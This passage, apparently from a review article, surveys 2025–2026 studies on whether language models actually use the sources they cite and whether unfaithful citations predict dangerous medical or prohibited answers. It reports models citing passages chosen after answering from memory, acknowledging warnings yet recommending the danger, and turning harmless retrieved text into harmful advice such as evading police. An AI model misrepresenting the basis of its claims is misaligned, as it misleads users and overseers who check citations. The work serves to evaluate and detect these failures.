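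In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) found a clearer effect with a different measure. They trained a medical search agent on worked examples and then rewarded it only for correct answers. Accuracy rose by 5 points, but the share of claims with no citation, or with a citation that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. When they gave credit for a correct answer only if the cited evidence supported every claim, this share fell to 4.7% and accuracy stayed about the same. They measured whether a citation supports a claim, not whether the source influenced the claim, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A model could learn to cite supporting passages more reliably and still choose them after deciding on the answer.

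### Changing a fact in the sources

Another kind of experiment changes a fact in the sources. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) picked a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

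| Question | Value in the edited passages | Model's answer | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the first iPhone made? | 1967 | 1967 | Passages |
| When did the Seljuk Empire begin? | 1866 | 1037 | Memory |
| When did the last season of *Jersey Shore* air? | 2029 | 2029, with a note that the date could be an error | Passages |

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters). The four models with 3 billion or more parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages, so a citation does not indicate that a claim came from a source.

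The share of claims that came from memory depends on how believable the false value is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. The share also depends on whether the researchers removed every trace of the original value. At first they left passage titles unchanged, so a model could read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" even though the text below it gave 2029. Correcting the titles lowered the same model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

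Abbas and colleagues also tested whether entailment models could identify which claims came from memory, and found that they did no better than chance. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument applies to ordinary use, where the passages usually agree with what the model remembers, but not to their experiment, where they had removed the remembered value from the passages. None of the 35 memory-based claims from the 7-billion-parameter model cited a passage containing the value in the claim, so a better checker should have found the contradictions.

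The best detector in the study compares the model's certainty about the value with and without the passages. Its AUROC averaged 0.79, but it mostly detects whether the model can produce the value without the passages, rather than whether it used them. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce the right value without any passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. The AUROC fell to 0.65 among claims for which the model could produce the right value without passages.

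That is too weak for routine flagging. If a miss is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when precision is above 1/(1 + *c*). If the two are equally bad, precision has to be above 0.5, and the highest precision in the study was 0.45. If a miss is five times as bad, the required precision drops to about 0.17, and flagging helped in some cases.

### Hiding the cited evidence

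Researchers can also hide the evidence a model cites and see whether its answer changes. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) did this in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* with small models that answer questions about videos. Each reasoning step the models write cites a rectangular region in certain frames. The researchers blacked out the cited regions and ran the models again. Blacking out any part of a video can change the answer, so they also blacked out regions of the same size elsewhere in the same frames.

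| Video dataset | What they blacked out | Correct answers that became wrong | With same-size regions elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER (simulated colliding objects) | Cited regions | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| NExT-QA (real videos) | Cited regions | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| NExT-QA | The named people or objects in every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% |

On NExT-QA, hiding the cited regions had almost no more effect than hiding other regions. The cited regions usually contained what the models had named, so the citations would have passed an ordinary check. But the named people and objects were visible in 14 of 16 frames on average, and a citation covered only two. Hiding them in every frame changed more answers. The small difference between hiding cited regions and hiding other regions could mean that the models didn't use the cited regions, or that they found the same information in other frames.

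Documents have the same problem. A report may give a figure in a chart and repeat it in the text and the summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for such copies in two sets of questions about long documents. In one set, 19.5% of the questions they checked had a copy of a necessary fact outside the location marked as the correct evidence. For questions that each model had answered correctly, they then hid either the marked location or every copy they had found.

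| Model | Answers still correct after hiding the marked location | Answers still correct after hiding every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Hiding only the marked location would make most of these answers look independent of the document. Hiding every copy shows that many of them did depend on it, though the percentages are rough because each model was tested on only 25 to 32 questions. Hiding every copy still can't show which one the model read. If two retrieved passages both contain the kidney warning and the assistant cites one of them, removing that passage may leave the advice unchanged even if the model used it. A detector that flags any citation whose removal changes nothing would wrongly flag that citation.

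Removing documents one at a time can also make too many of them look influential. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, give an example in which the citations matched the expected sources, yet one cited document had little influence and seven uncited ones changed the output. But their threshold for "influential" is usually the median influence for that question, so about half the documents normally pass it. Their score also counts any change in wording, even if the meaning stays the same.

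Citations are also more informative in some media than in others. *OmniTrace* (2026), a study of models that process text, sound and video, compared hiding the parts of the input that Qwen2.5-Omni cited with hiding the same number of parts chosen by the paper's own attribution method. For documents, hiding the parts chosen by the method had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the cited parts. For audio it had 3.1 times the effect, and for video there was no difference.

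### Changing the reasoning and the search

Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency (R2C) changes the steps that lead to the sources. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) present it in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* as a way to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. It is for systems that alternate between reasoning and searching. The system first answers normally. R2C then reruns it several times, and each time makes one of three changes, chosen at random:

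- **Query paraphrasing:** The model rewords one of its search queries and continues from there.
- **Critical rethinking:** The model treats what it has found so far as unhelpful or misleading and writes a new query.
- **Answer validation:** The model checks its final answer against the question and a summary of the retrieved documents. If the answer fails, it starts a new line of reasoning.

A different query can retrieve different documents, which can change every later step. The confidence score is the share of reruns that give the original answer:

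confidence = matching answers / number of reruns.

If 7 of 10 reruns still tell the patient that the combination is safe, the score is 0.7.

Soudani and colleagues tested R2C on five search systems and three sets of general-knowledge questions, counting an answer as bad if it didn't exactly match a reference answer. R2C's average AUROC for detecting bad answers was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the next-best method, which prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true. When they used the score to decide whether a system should decline to answer, the decisions were right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

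R2C could help with the drug question. If the original search found only passage 1, a reworded query might find the kidney warning in passage 2, and the changed answer would lower the score. But if none of the reruns found passage 2, the system could give the same dangerous "yes" every time and score 1.0. Post-rationalised answers could also score 1.0, because R2C measures how stable an answer is, and a model that ignores its sources may repeat the same answer from memory.

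### What an unfaithful citation implies about safety

When a citation is unfaithful, the model didn't base its claim on the source it cites, but the claim may still be correct and harmless. Suppose the model learned about the kidney warning during training, warns the patient from memory, and then looks for a source and cites passage 2. The advice is good even though the citation is unfaithful. If the model instead reads passage 1 and answers "Yes, you can take them together", its advice could injure the patient despite the faithful citation. The answer that dates the first iPhone to 1967 is also false even though it is faithful to its source.

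Relying on memory can be the safer behaviour. If someone altered a guideline to recommend ten times the correct dose, a model that gave the correct dose from memory would count as ignoring its sources, while one that copied the error would count as using them. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a model behaves well when it rejects an impossible date. It may be safer still to report the value in the source and warn that it looks wrong, as in the *Jersey Shore* answer. The largest Qwen model did this in about a quarter of cases, but the scoring groups these answers with those that repeat the false value without comment.

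Unfaithful citations make errors harder for people to catch. A doctor who opens the cited passage and finds the same advice may conclude that the model based its answer on the passage, and so may not recheck the advice after the guideline changes.

A misleading justification can also do harm when the recommendation is right. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that correctly recommends a heart drug but claims that it reduces cardiac events by 38%, when the trial found 14%. A doctor who believed the higher figure might monitor the patient less closely or dismiss other treatments. A support checker might catch this error because the figure conflicts with the trial.

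The planting, substitution and masking experiments did not label any answers for harm, and most of their questions were about things like films, history and everyday videos. Their rates, such as the 14% chance that a citation moves when someone plants four words, therefore can't be converted into rates of unsafe advice.

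## Experiments that measure both source use and harm

Researchers can compare whole systems to see whether those that stray from their sources also give more dangerous advice. They can also score individual outputs for both source use and harm, to see whether the outputs that misuse their sources are the dangerous ones. Scores for individual outputs are more useful here because a detector has to classify individual outputs, but most of the studies below only compare systems.

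### Acknowledging a conflict and recommending the danger anyway

Suppose the patient with kidney disease gets this answer: "A newer warning advises against the combination for people with kidney disease. However, the general guide lists it as safe, so you can go ahead." A check for missed conflicts would pass the answer because it reports the disagreement, but the advice is as dangerous as a plain "yes".

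In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (May 2026), Yu and colleagues call this pseudo-reconciliation. They tested for it with six scripted four-turn dialogues. In one, the user asks about the benefits of vitamin D, then whether high doses are safe without supervision, then which of the contradictory sources is right, and finally what dose to take. Others end with the user asking whether to put all their retirement savings into cryptocurrency, or whether to take ten times the recommended dose of a herbal supplement.

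At each turn, the retriever adds five documents to the model's input, and most earlier documents stay there. The researchers put false claims into 30% of the documents and varied which turns these could appear in. Each model went through 216 dialogues.

They then counted an answer to the third question as acknowledging the conflict if it contained certain keywords, such as "however". Separately, a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, rated the danger of each answer from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or more counted as dangerous.

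| Model | Acknowledged the conflict | Acknowledged it, not counting "however" | Gave dangerous advice at the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 21% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 22% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 11% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 4% | 18% |

The models that acknowledged conflicts more often also gave dangerous advice more often. But these are four different models, and Qwen2.5-7B could be more dangerous than Mistral-7B for reasons unrelated to how it handles conflicts.

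### Whether acknowledgement predicts danger within a model

To remove the differences between models, Yu and colleagues looked at one model at a time. They split its dialogues into those in which it acknowledged the conflict and those in which it didn't, and computed

gap = share dangerous with acknowledgement − share dangerous without it.

If acknowledging a conflict led to safer advice, the gap would be well below zero. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, they shuffled the acknowledgement labels 10,000 times and counted how often a gap as large appeared.

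| Model | Gap (percentage points) | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +6 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | +3 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B | −9 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +15 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +10 | below 0.01 |

For the four smaller models, acknowledgement and danger look unrelated. For the two larger ones, dangerous advice was more common after an acknowledgement.

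A detector could flag every dialogue in which the model doesn't acknowledge the conflict. Based on the published rates, for Qwen2.5-7B it would catch about 47% of the dangerous dialogues and wrongly flag about 54% of the safe ones, which is no better than guessing at random. For Qwen2.5-14B, it would catch about 51% of the dangerous dialogues and wrongly flag about 84% of the safe ones, which is much worse than guessing.

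A moderate benefit is still possible for the smaller models. A further test ruled out gaps of more than 15 points in either direction, but that is a wide margin when Mistral-7B's danger rate is only 18%. Llama-3-8B's gap of −9 points would be a worthwhile improvement if it were real. The 216 dialogues also come from only six scripts, so they provide less information than 216 independent dialogues would.

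### How far to trust the danger labels

The automated judge, Qwen2.5-3B, barely agreed with human annotators. Two annotators rated 194 responses and found about 15% dangerous, while the judge rated 41% as dangerous. Cohen's kappa was 0.12 between the judge and the annotators, compared with 0.66 between the two annotators. The judge's typical mistake was to rate a response as dangerous because it discussed a risk, even if the response advised against taking that risk.

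This mistake could distort the main result. Answers that acknowledge a conflict usually discuss risks, so the judge may have rated them as dangerous too often. That would increase the gap, and could account for some or all of the positive gap in the two larger models.

It also makes the effect of model size uncertain. According to the automated judges, the rate of dangerous advice rose from 55% for the smallest Qwen model to 94% for the largest. But a different judge, Qwen2.5-7B, scored the largest model, and it was even more likely to label responses dangerous. When people labelled 25 responses from each model, the rates were 18%, 15%, 22% and 24%, from the smallest model to the largest.

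The human labels also cast doubt on the ranking in the first table. In the sample of 194, people found danger in 18% of Mistral-7B's responses and 15% of Qwen2.5-7B's. In a later sample, the figures were 6% for Mistral-7B and 15% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The within-model result is better supported. With human labels for both acknowledgement and danger, the gap for each of the four smaller models was between −2.2 and +1.3 points. These numbers support the direction of the finding but not its precision, because there were only 50 dialogues per model and some of the figures are hard to reconcile. For example, Mistral-7B acknowledged the conflict in 8% of its dialogues, or four, but the reported danger rate among those is 6.3%, which is impossible with four dialogues.

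### Making models acknowledge conflicts

Yu and colleagues also changed the prompt to test more directly whether acknowledgement makes advice safer. In one instruction, they told the model to express uncertainty when the evidence was contradictory. In another, they told it to begin by identifying the contradictions.

| Model | Extra instruction | Acknowledged the conflict | Dangerous, according to the judge | Dangerous, according to people |
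|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 51% | 67% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Express uncertainty | 87% | 35% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 24% | 39% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B | Express uncertainty | 92% | 47% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 12% | 18% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | Identify contradictions first | 97% | 57% | 5% |

Each instruction made acknowledgement much more common, but only Qwen2.5-7B's advice became clearly safer. The human ratings cover 25 responses per row, so the small differences for the other two models mean little. Mistral-7B's large increase in danger disappears in the human ratings, so it was probably an error by the judge.

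Once a model acknowledges nearly every conflict, acknowledgement also no longer helps distinguish safe answers from dangerous ones, because both contain it. A detector would have to compare the final recommendation with the warning, not just check whether the answer mentions it.

The same judge rated GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as dangerous in at most 0.5% of dialogues under the ordinary prompt. With the instruction to identify contradictions first, the rates rose to 7.4% for GPT-4o and 38.9% for GPT-4o-mini, though people didn't check whether these increases were real. All the models in the study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Yu and colleagues make no claim about the largest models.

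### Systems that do better on both measures

Comparisons of whole systems are more encouraging. The *MAM-AI* study of the assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar tested three models with three prompts each. It measured harm on 312 clinical cases from Kenya. To measure support, it gave the models the correct guideline passages for 2,989 other questions and counted answers that contradicted the passages or added unsupported claims.

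| Model | Unfaithful answers | Potentially harmful answers | Dangerous answers out of 312, by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | 6.3–6.7% | 24.4–31.4% | 4, 11, 15 |
| Gemma 4 | 2.6–3.6% | 12.8–17.0% | 0, 1, 0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–3.7% | 4.2–12.5% | 1, 0, 0 |

Across the nine combinations of model and prompt, the unfaithful and potentially harmful rates correlate at about 0.97. However, this doesn't show that a support checker would find the harmful answers, because the two rates come from different questions. A weak model may make more mistakes of every kind without making them in the same answers.

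The rates also suggest that a checker would miss a lot. With one of the prompts, 31.4% of Gemma 3n's answers were potentially harmful and 6.5% were unfaithful. If both rates applied to the same set of answers, at least 79% of the harmful ones would be faithful to their sources. (The true share might be lower, because models probably stray from their sources more often when the retriever finds poor passages.)

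The correlation depends heavily on how strictly "unsupported" is defined. The developers made a second estimate to correct for unfaithful answers that their detector had missed. It counted sound medical advice as unsupported if the three passages didn't contain it, which penalised long answers. By this estimate, 96% of Qwen3.5-397B's answers were unfaithful with the prompt that produced the fewest potentially harmful answers of all, and the correlation with harm fell to about −0.4. The developers don't rely on this estimate, partly because it extrapolates from 50 answers per combination. However, a support checker that penalises every addition could also count sound advice against an answer.

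Chen and colleagues, who trained the medical search agent MedAgent-R1, also scored its safety on 1,000 health consultations. Rewarding only correct answers raised the accuracy score by 9.5 points but the safety score by just 0.8, which could easily be chance. Adding a reward for evidence-based answers raised the safety score by a further 13.2 points. The same training also sharply reduced unsupported claims, so this result is some of the best evidence that support and safety can improve together. However, the study compares averages, and the new reward could have made answers safer in other ways, such as by making them more cautious.

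### Two labels on the same answers

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a detector needs. The study gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Clinicians had written a short note with the relevant evidence for each question, and a radiologist had labelled every answer option in advance for both contradiction and high risk. A wrong answer counts as a contradiction if it directly contradicts the note, and as a high-risk error if acting on it could plausibly cause serious harm, delay or mismanagement.

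| What the models received | Correct | Contradictions | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Documents from a single search | 76.0% | 11.7% | 9.6% |
| Report from several rounds of search and reasoning | 78.1% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| The clinicians' note | 94.1% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Giving models the note sharply reduced both kinds of error, but real systems can't match this because the clinicians who wrote the note already knew the right answers. In the two middle rows, replacing the single search with several rounds reduced contradictions from 11.7% to 9.0%, but high-risk errors rose slightly, from 9.6% to 10.3%. A developer who tracked only contradictions would have concluded that the system had become safer.

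These averages don't show how often the two errors occur in the same answer. In the third row, a detector that caught every contradiction could find at most 87% of the high-risk errors (9.0 / 10.3). It would find none if the two labels never fell on the same answer, which is arithmetically possible. The labels on the options make the overlap straightforward to count, but the count would need careful interpretation because the contradictions are with the clinicians' note, not with the documents the models retrieved.

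### Harmful answers with harmless documents

The studies so far mostly concern harmful error, but *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) examines prohibited content. It tested eleven models from 2023 and 2024 on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, and used Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% without documents to 9.2% with them. Eight of the eleven models changed markedly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed very safe in both conditions.

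Harmful documents found by the retriever account for only a small part of the increase. An and colleagues counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if at least one contained a harmful answer to the question, and 94.7% of the sets were safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the questions with safe sets and 31.5% of those with unsafe sets.

Bayes' rule then gives the share of unsafe answers that came with safe documents. Out of 1,000 harmful questions, about 947 would have safe sets, and 7.9% of those (75) would get unsafe answers. The other 53 would have unsafe sets, and 31.5% of those (17) would get unsafe answers. So 75 of the 92 unsafe answers would come with safe documents:

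P(safe documents | unsafe answer) = (0.947 × 0.079) / (0.947 × 0.079 + 0.053 × 0.315) = 0.0748 / 0.0915 ≈ 82%.

An unsafe set of documents made an unsafe answer about four times as likely, but such sets were rare. Replacing every unsafe set with a safe one would have lowered the rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to about 7.9%, still far above the 0.3% rate without documents.

The 82% may be somewhat too high. A paragraph counted as harmful only if two language models both labeled it harmful, so some harmful paragraphs may have been counted as safe.

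An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came with safe documents and found two ways in which they arose:

- **Repurposed facts:** The model uses harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it turned a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit.
- **Added knowledge:** The model adds harmful information from its own memory, despite an instruction to use only the documents.

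A support check is much better suited to the second kind, because harmful details from memory don't appear in the documents and the check should flag them. When a model repurposes facts, the facts are in the documents and only the model's use of them is new. A checker might flag the sentence that recommends evading the police, but only if it treated that advice as a separate claim. The examples don't show how common each kind is, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the 82% a support check would catch.

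Gemma-7B gave few unsafe answers with retrieval, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in its documents. The researchers conclude that it seemed safe partly because it failed to find information.

### Separating the answer from the topic

An and colleagues used whatever documents their retriever found, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of harmful information from the effect of text about a dangerous topic. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (September 2026) chose the documents themselves. In RAG-Safety-Bench, each of 346 harmful questions is asked with no documents, with an article that contains the answer, with articles on the same topic that don't contain the answer, or with random harmless articles. The table shows the share of questions that each model answered with the correct harmful information.

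| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three safety classifiers also voted on whether each response was harmful. All five models gave the most harmful responses when given the answer and the fewest when given random articles, so a long input doesn't by itself make a model unsafe. With articles on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi was slightly less safe, and Qwen clearly less safe.

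The earlier finding that safe documents can make a model unsafe therefore holds for some models but not for most of those in the newer test. The results may differ because the studies used different models or questions, or because the 2025 study misclassified some harmful paragraphs as safe.

Detection also depends on where the harmful information comes from. Suppose a retriever finds the article containing the answer for half the questions and only related articles for the other half. At the rates in the table, about 83% of Qwen's correct harmful answers would have a source that contains the harmful information. A support check would pass most of those answers and could catch only some of the rest.

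When given random articles, models often declined requests because they couldn't find the information, not because the requests were harmful. Most evaluations count both kinds of refusal as safe, but a model that refuses only because it lacks the information will stop refusing once the retriever finds a document that contains it.

The harm labels are also uncertain. Agreement between pairs of classifiers ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, and the classifiers differed widely on some topics. For questions about fraud and scams, WildGuard flagged 16.2% of responses and ShieldGemma flagged 0.2%. A support score could therefore appear to detect harm well or poorly depending on which classifier supplied the labels.

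Documents that oppose a harmful request can also make models less safe. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) compares sources that range from opposing the request to directly enabling it. Harmfulness increased in all eight models as the sources became more enabling, and it was already higher with opposing sources than with no sources. In one test, the user asks the model to rewrite a Wikipedia section to suggest that Ukraine committed genocide in the Donbas, and the retrieved article debunks that claim. A support check would have a good chance of catching the rewritten section, because it contradicts the article.

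### Answers that are faithful to bad evidence

A support check has no such advantage when the harmful claim comes from the source. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tests this by replacing the treatments in clinical trials with unsuitable ones, in one case a toaster, and having models answer medical questions from the altered trials. It found that the false evidence could override the models' safety constraints.

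The same can happen when users supply the text. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) combines pieces of harmful text with nine ordinary tasks, counts the harmful outputs, and scores how closely the outputs follow the supplied text. In a task such as translation, the output is harmful because it follows a harmful text closely, so a high support score could be a warning sign.

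### Warnings that keep their evidence and lose their force

An output can also mention the right evidence but make it seem unimportant. For the drug question, an assistant might reply, "The newer warning mentions kidney disease, but precautions like this are routine."

In *Grounded but Misleading*, An, Ng and colleagues (2026) tested how people rate explanations like this. They used 18 scam messages that a detector had correctly identified, and had GPT-5.2 explain the words that had most influenced the detector. Some explanations treated these words as signs of a scam, while others mentioned the same kind of evidence but played it down. For a message that threatens to lock the reader's bank account, a misleading explanation described account suspensions as a normal part of fraud prevention.

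Twenty-eight people and two language models rated the explanations from 1 to 5. "Grounding" here means how much the explanation seemed to refer to specific evidence in the message.

| Rater | Grounding: accurate explanation | Grounding: misleading explanation | Helpfulness: accurate explanation | Helpfulness: misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.89 | 3.66 | 4.27 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.00 | 3.44 | 4.89 | 1.00 |
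| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 1.50 |

People rated the misleading explanations much less helpful but almost as well grounded. In a comparison of each person's own ratings, helpfulness fell by 1.41 points and grounding by 0.39. The drop in grounding could be due to chance, but the study had too few people to rule out a drop of nearly a full point. The language models' helpfulness ratings also fell far more than their grounding ratings.

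The study measured opinions rather than harm, and no one had to decide whether to trust a message. The low helpfulness ratings suggest that many people noticed something was wrong. The researchers also produced the misleading explanations deliberately, so the results don't show how often models write them unprompted.

Checking each claim against the source might work better than judging the response's grounding as a whole. The scam message contains nothing about how banks prevent fraud, so it doesn't support the reassuring sentence, even though it does contain the words that sentence explains. The check would fail, though, if it also had access to a bank's web page that describes genuine account suspensions.

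## Expert reviews of medical and legal answers

Language models supplied many of the harm labels in the last section, and in one study those labels barely agreed with people's judgements. Specialists can label harm with more authority because they know what can happen when a patient misses a test or a lawyer relies on an overruled case. They can also judge realistic cases, with the missing details and vague questions that exam-style benchmarks leave out. But their time is expensive, so expert reviews tend to be small, and specialists don't always agree.

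### Severe errors in real consultations

The largest set of such labels comes from NOHARM, a benchmark for which Wu and colleagues had physicians rate possible actions in 100 real consultations. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings. A 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 means that omitting it could. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

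In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to allergy specialists. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion after preventive medicines, and got a worse grade.

The physicians' ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This figure overstates their agreement, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The physicians mostly agreed on whether to take an action, but they agreed less on how much harm a mistake would do.

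The 2026 version also tests whether irrelevant details change the advice. Specialists approved ten changes to each case that should make no difference, such as an extra item of medical history. These changes added 1,000 variants. A language model grades the answers against the physicians' ratings. Its agreement with the physicians (kappa 0.80) was about the same as agreement among the physicians (0.78).

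The share of cases with at least one severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across models. Clinical retrieval tools, which search medical articles and guidelines before answering, had the lowest rates. Retrieval may have helped, but these tools also differ from general chatbots in their instructions and choice of sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

### The limit that omissions set

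Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so checking only the statements in an answer could catch at most about a fifth of them.

The practical figure would be lower because sources support some harmful recommendations, like the plain "yes" that passage 1 supports in the drug example, and because checkers miss some unsupported claims. The medical fact-checker that Vladika and colleagues built caught about half of the false facts in most of its question sets. At that rate, a check would find roughly 10 of every 100 severe errors.

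This limit applies to individual errors, so a check could still flag more than a fifth of harmful answers. An answer that leaves out a critical test may also contain an invented dose, and flagging the dose would bring the whole answer to a reviewer's attention. However, a reviewer who corrected only the dose would still miss the omission.

The 80% also depends on how the study counted errors. In the first version of NOHARM, omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors, but they also made up 63.9% for a simulated adviser that picked actions at random. Much of the omission share therefore reflects what was on the list of possible actions. The grader also often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor asking a narrow question may not have expected the answer to cover.

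Omissions probably make up a smaller share of severe errors for retrieval tools alone. Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up more of the severe errors in models that performed worse (a rank correlation of −0.77 between performance and omission), and the retrieval tools performed best. A source check might therefore catch more than a fifth of the retrieval tools' severe errors, but there would be fewer to catch. NOHARM did not evaluate citations, so its results can't show whether the harmful answers were also the poorly supported ones.

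### When retrieval makes answers worse

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B with and without retrieval on 100 real patient questions and 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers used expert answers to list the essential facts for each question, 1,924 in total. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 judgements of the retrieved passages, the citations and the answers.

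An essential fact appeared in 21.8% of the retrieved passages. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages contained one. With these passages in the input, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and the share that were complete fell by 2.5 percentage points. Llama's answers got slightly worse on both measures. The smaller differences could be due to chance. The experts agreed only moderately about factuality, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, and better about completeness, with 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

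A support checker could catch some of these errors, but probably not all of them. GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, and cited a study that used 400 mg but didn't address safety. A good support checker should flag that claim. When the question was whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of this material in its answer. A support checker would probably pass those sentences, because the passages support them.

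Citing an irrelevant passage was a weak warning sign of a factual error. Llama's statements were wrong 14.7% of the time when they cited a passage with no essential fact in it, compared with 6.0% when they cited a relevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 4.8% and 2.9%, so if every statement with an irrelevant citation were flagged, fewer than one in twenty of the flagged statements would contain a factual error. Checking whether a passage supports the statement that cites it might work better, since a passage can be relevant to the question without supporting that statement.

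Newer models have this problem too. Standard retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on published clinical cases by 5.0 points. Kim and colleagues recovered most of the loss by rewriting the search queries and filtering out irrelevant passages, but GPT-5.4 still did about as well without retrieval.

In 40 real dermatology cases, dermatologists judged more of the leading diagnoses appropriate with the improved pipeline (46.7%) than with standard retrieval (40.8%) or no retrieval (36.7%). But all three approaches missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases. There was no sign that better evidence reduced these misses, though the sample is too small to rule out a real difference.

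### How many omissions the retrieved text could reveal

A checker can find an omission by comparing the answer with the retrieved text only if the missing fact is in that text. The results from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often that is the case. This is the calculation for GPT-4o:

| Essential facts | Share of all essential facts | Share left out of the answer | Omissions per 100 essential facts |
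|---|---|---|---|
| In a passage the model cited | 30.6% | 33.2% | 10.2 |
| In a retrieved passage it didn't cite | 10.1% | 41.2% | 4.2 |
| In no retrieved passage | 59.3% | 43.6% | 25.9 |

For GPT-4o, the retrieved text contained the omitted information in 14 of about 40 cases (36%), compared with 34% for Llama. A checker that reads only the cited passages would have access to it less often, in about 25% of cases for GPT-4o and 17% for Llama.

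If the 36% also held for severe omissions in NOHARM, a check for both omissions and unsupported claims could catch at most about 49 of every 100 severe errors (20 + 0.36 × 80), up from 20. This is only an illustration, because an essential fact isn't the same as an action whose omission causes severe harm, and specialised clinical tools may retrieve more of the information needed.

Real checkers would also miss many of the omissions they could detect. In the study of clinical notes by Fox and colleagues, the more sensitive method found 36.9% of the notes with omissions. At that rate, looking for omissions would catch about 11 additional severe errors per 100, rather than the 29 that a perfect checker would catch. False alarms would probably also be more common than with clinical notes, since nearly four in five of the retrieved passages contained nothing essential.

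Retrieval also caused some omissions that checking the answer against the retrieved text can't detect. Of the essential facts that appeared in none of the passages, Llama included 46.7% when it answered from memory but only 39.4% when it had passages. One way to find these omissions would be to have the model answer again without documents and compare the two answers, though this could introduce errors from memory.

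### Misapplying the right guideline

A system can retrieve the right guideline and still apply it wrongly. *CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 33 questions about Written Exposure Therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients write about their trauma. The models answered each question once with the right passages, once with those passages mixed with distracting ones, and once with plausible but wrong passages.

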